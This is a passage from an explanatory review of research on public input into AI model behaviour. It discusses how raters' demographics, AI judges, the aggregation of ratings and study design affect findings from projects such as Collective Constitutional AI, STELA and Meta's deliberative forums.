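Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more like white and liberal participants do. Two human experts agreed with its scores on 85 per cent of 50 replies, but two people cannot represent all the groups in the study. The models trained on Black participants' ratings may have suited Black users well. Testing this would have required members of each group to rate both models.

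*AltRA-Test* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It tests whether an AI judge can stand in for human raters, using a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. Four AI judges passed when all the raters were pooled, but only one of them passed in each of 13 demographic groups separately. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

The way Ali and colleagues combined the ratings had a larger effect than the raters' gender. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority rating of each reply and 0.039 for training only on unanimous ratings. Keeping every rating also leaves more examples to train on, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because averaging left only one rating per reply and still reduced toxicity by 0.229. A developer who recruits a diverse group and then takes a majority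 vote may lose much of what the diversity added.

### How much a demographic label predicts

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, studied three datasets in which many people had judged whether the same texts were offensive. No single trait, such as age or gender, explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in judgements of the same text. Two people from the same demographic group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two people from different groups.

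The researchers then trained language models to predict these judgements, with and without the rater's demographic profile. The profile improved predictions of average judgements but not of individual ones. When the models also reasoned about how the profile might matter, their mean squared error in predicting the population's average judgement fell from 0.120 to 0.075.

Averaging many people's answers largely cancels out personal differences but preserves a small difference shared by a whole group. If members of a group are 5 percentage points more likely than others to find a remark offensive, nobody could detect the difference from one member's answer, but it would affect the average of a thousand members' answers.

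Demographic balance is worth having in public input, but it guarantees little about the range of participants' opinions, since one Latina participant, for example, can't speak for all Latinas. Organisers who want a range of views could ask recruits about their views directly.

### Contrasts with more than one possible cause

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI mostly agreed with one another, while OpenAI's participants often disagreed with the company's rules on political and sexual content. The first group voted on general rules, and the second ranked particular replies. Anthropic's partners also kept the statements with the broadest support, whereas OpenAI looked for the largest gaps between its rules and the public's preferences. Either of these differences could have produced the contrast, so it doesn't show that Americans agree about AI and people elsewhere do not.

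Some of STELA's rules are more specific than the vaguest principles in the Public constitution. Discussion may have made them more specific, because participants had to explain their views. But the participants also came from particular communities and reacted to concrete conversations, and researchers wrote the rules on their behalf. Meta's 2023 and 2024 forums both involved discussion, but they can't show a trend in opinion because both the countries and the proposals changed between them.

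Comparisons within a study are more informative than comparisons between studies. Meta's forums had control groups, and Hafid and colleagues applied several selection rules to the same votes. Zhang and colleagues varied only the candidate replies, and Ali and colleagues varied only whose ratings they used.

A public-input project could test the effects of the question and the discussion together at little extra cost. It could randomly divide 1,000 people from one pool into four groups of 250. Two groups would vote on general rules and two would judge particular replies, and one group of each kind would discuss the subject first. Comparing support for a rule between the 500 people who discussed the subject and the 500 who did not would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, or somewhat more because people in the same discussion influence one another. The organisers could then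 count the votes in several ways, train a model on each group's results, and ask people from all four groups which model they would rather use.
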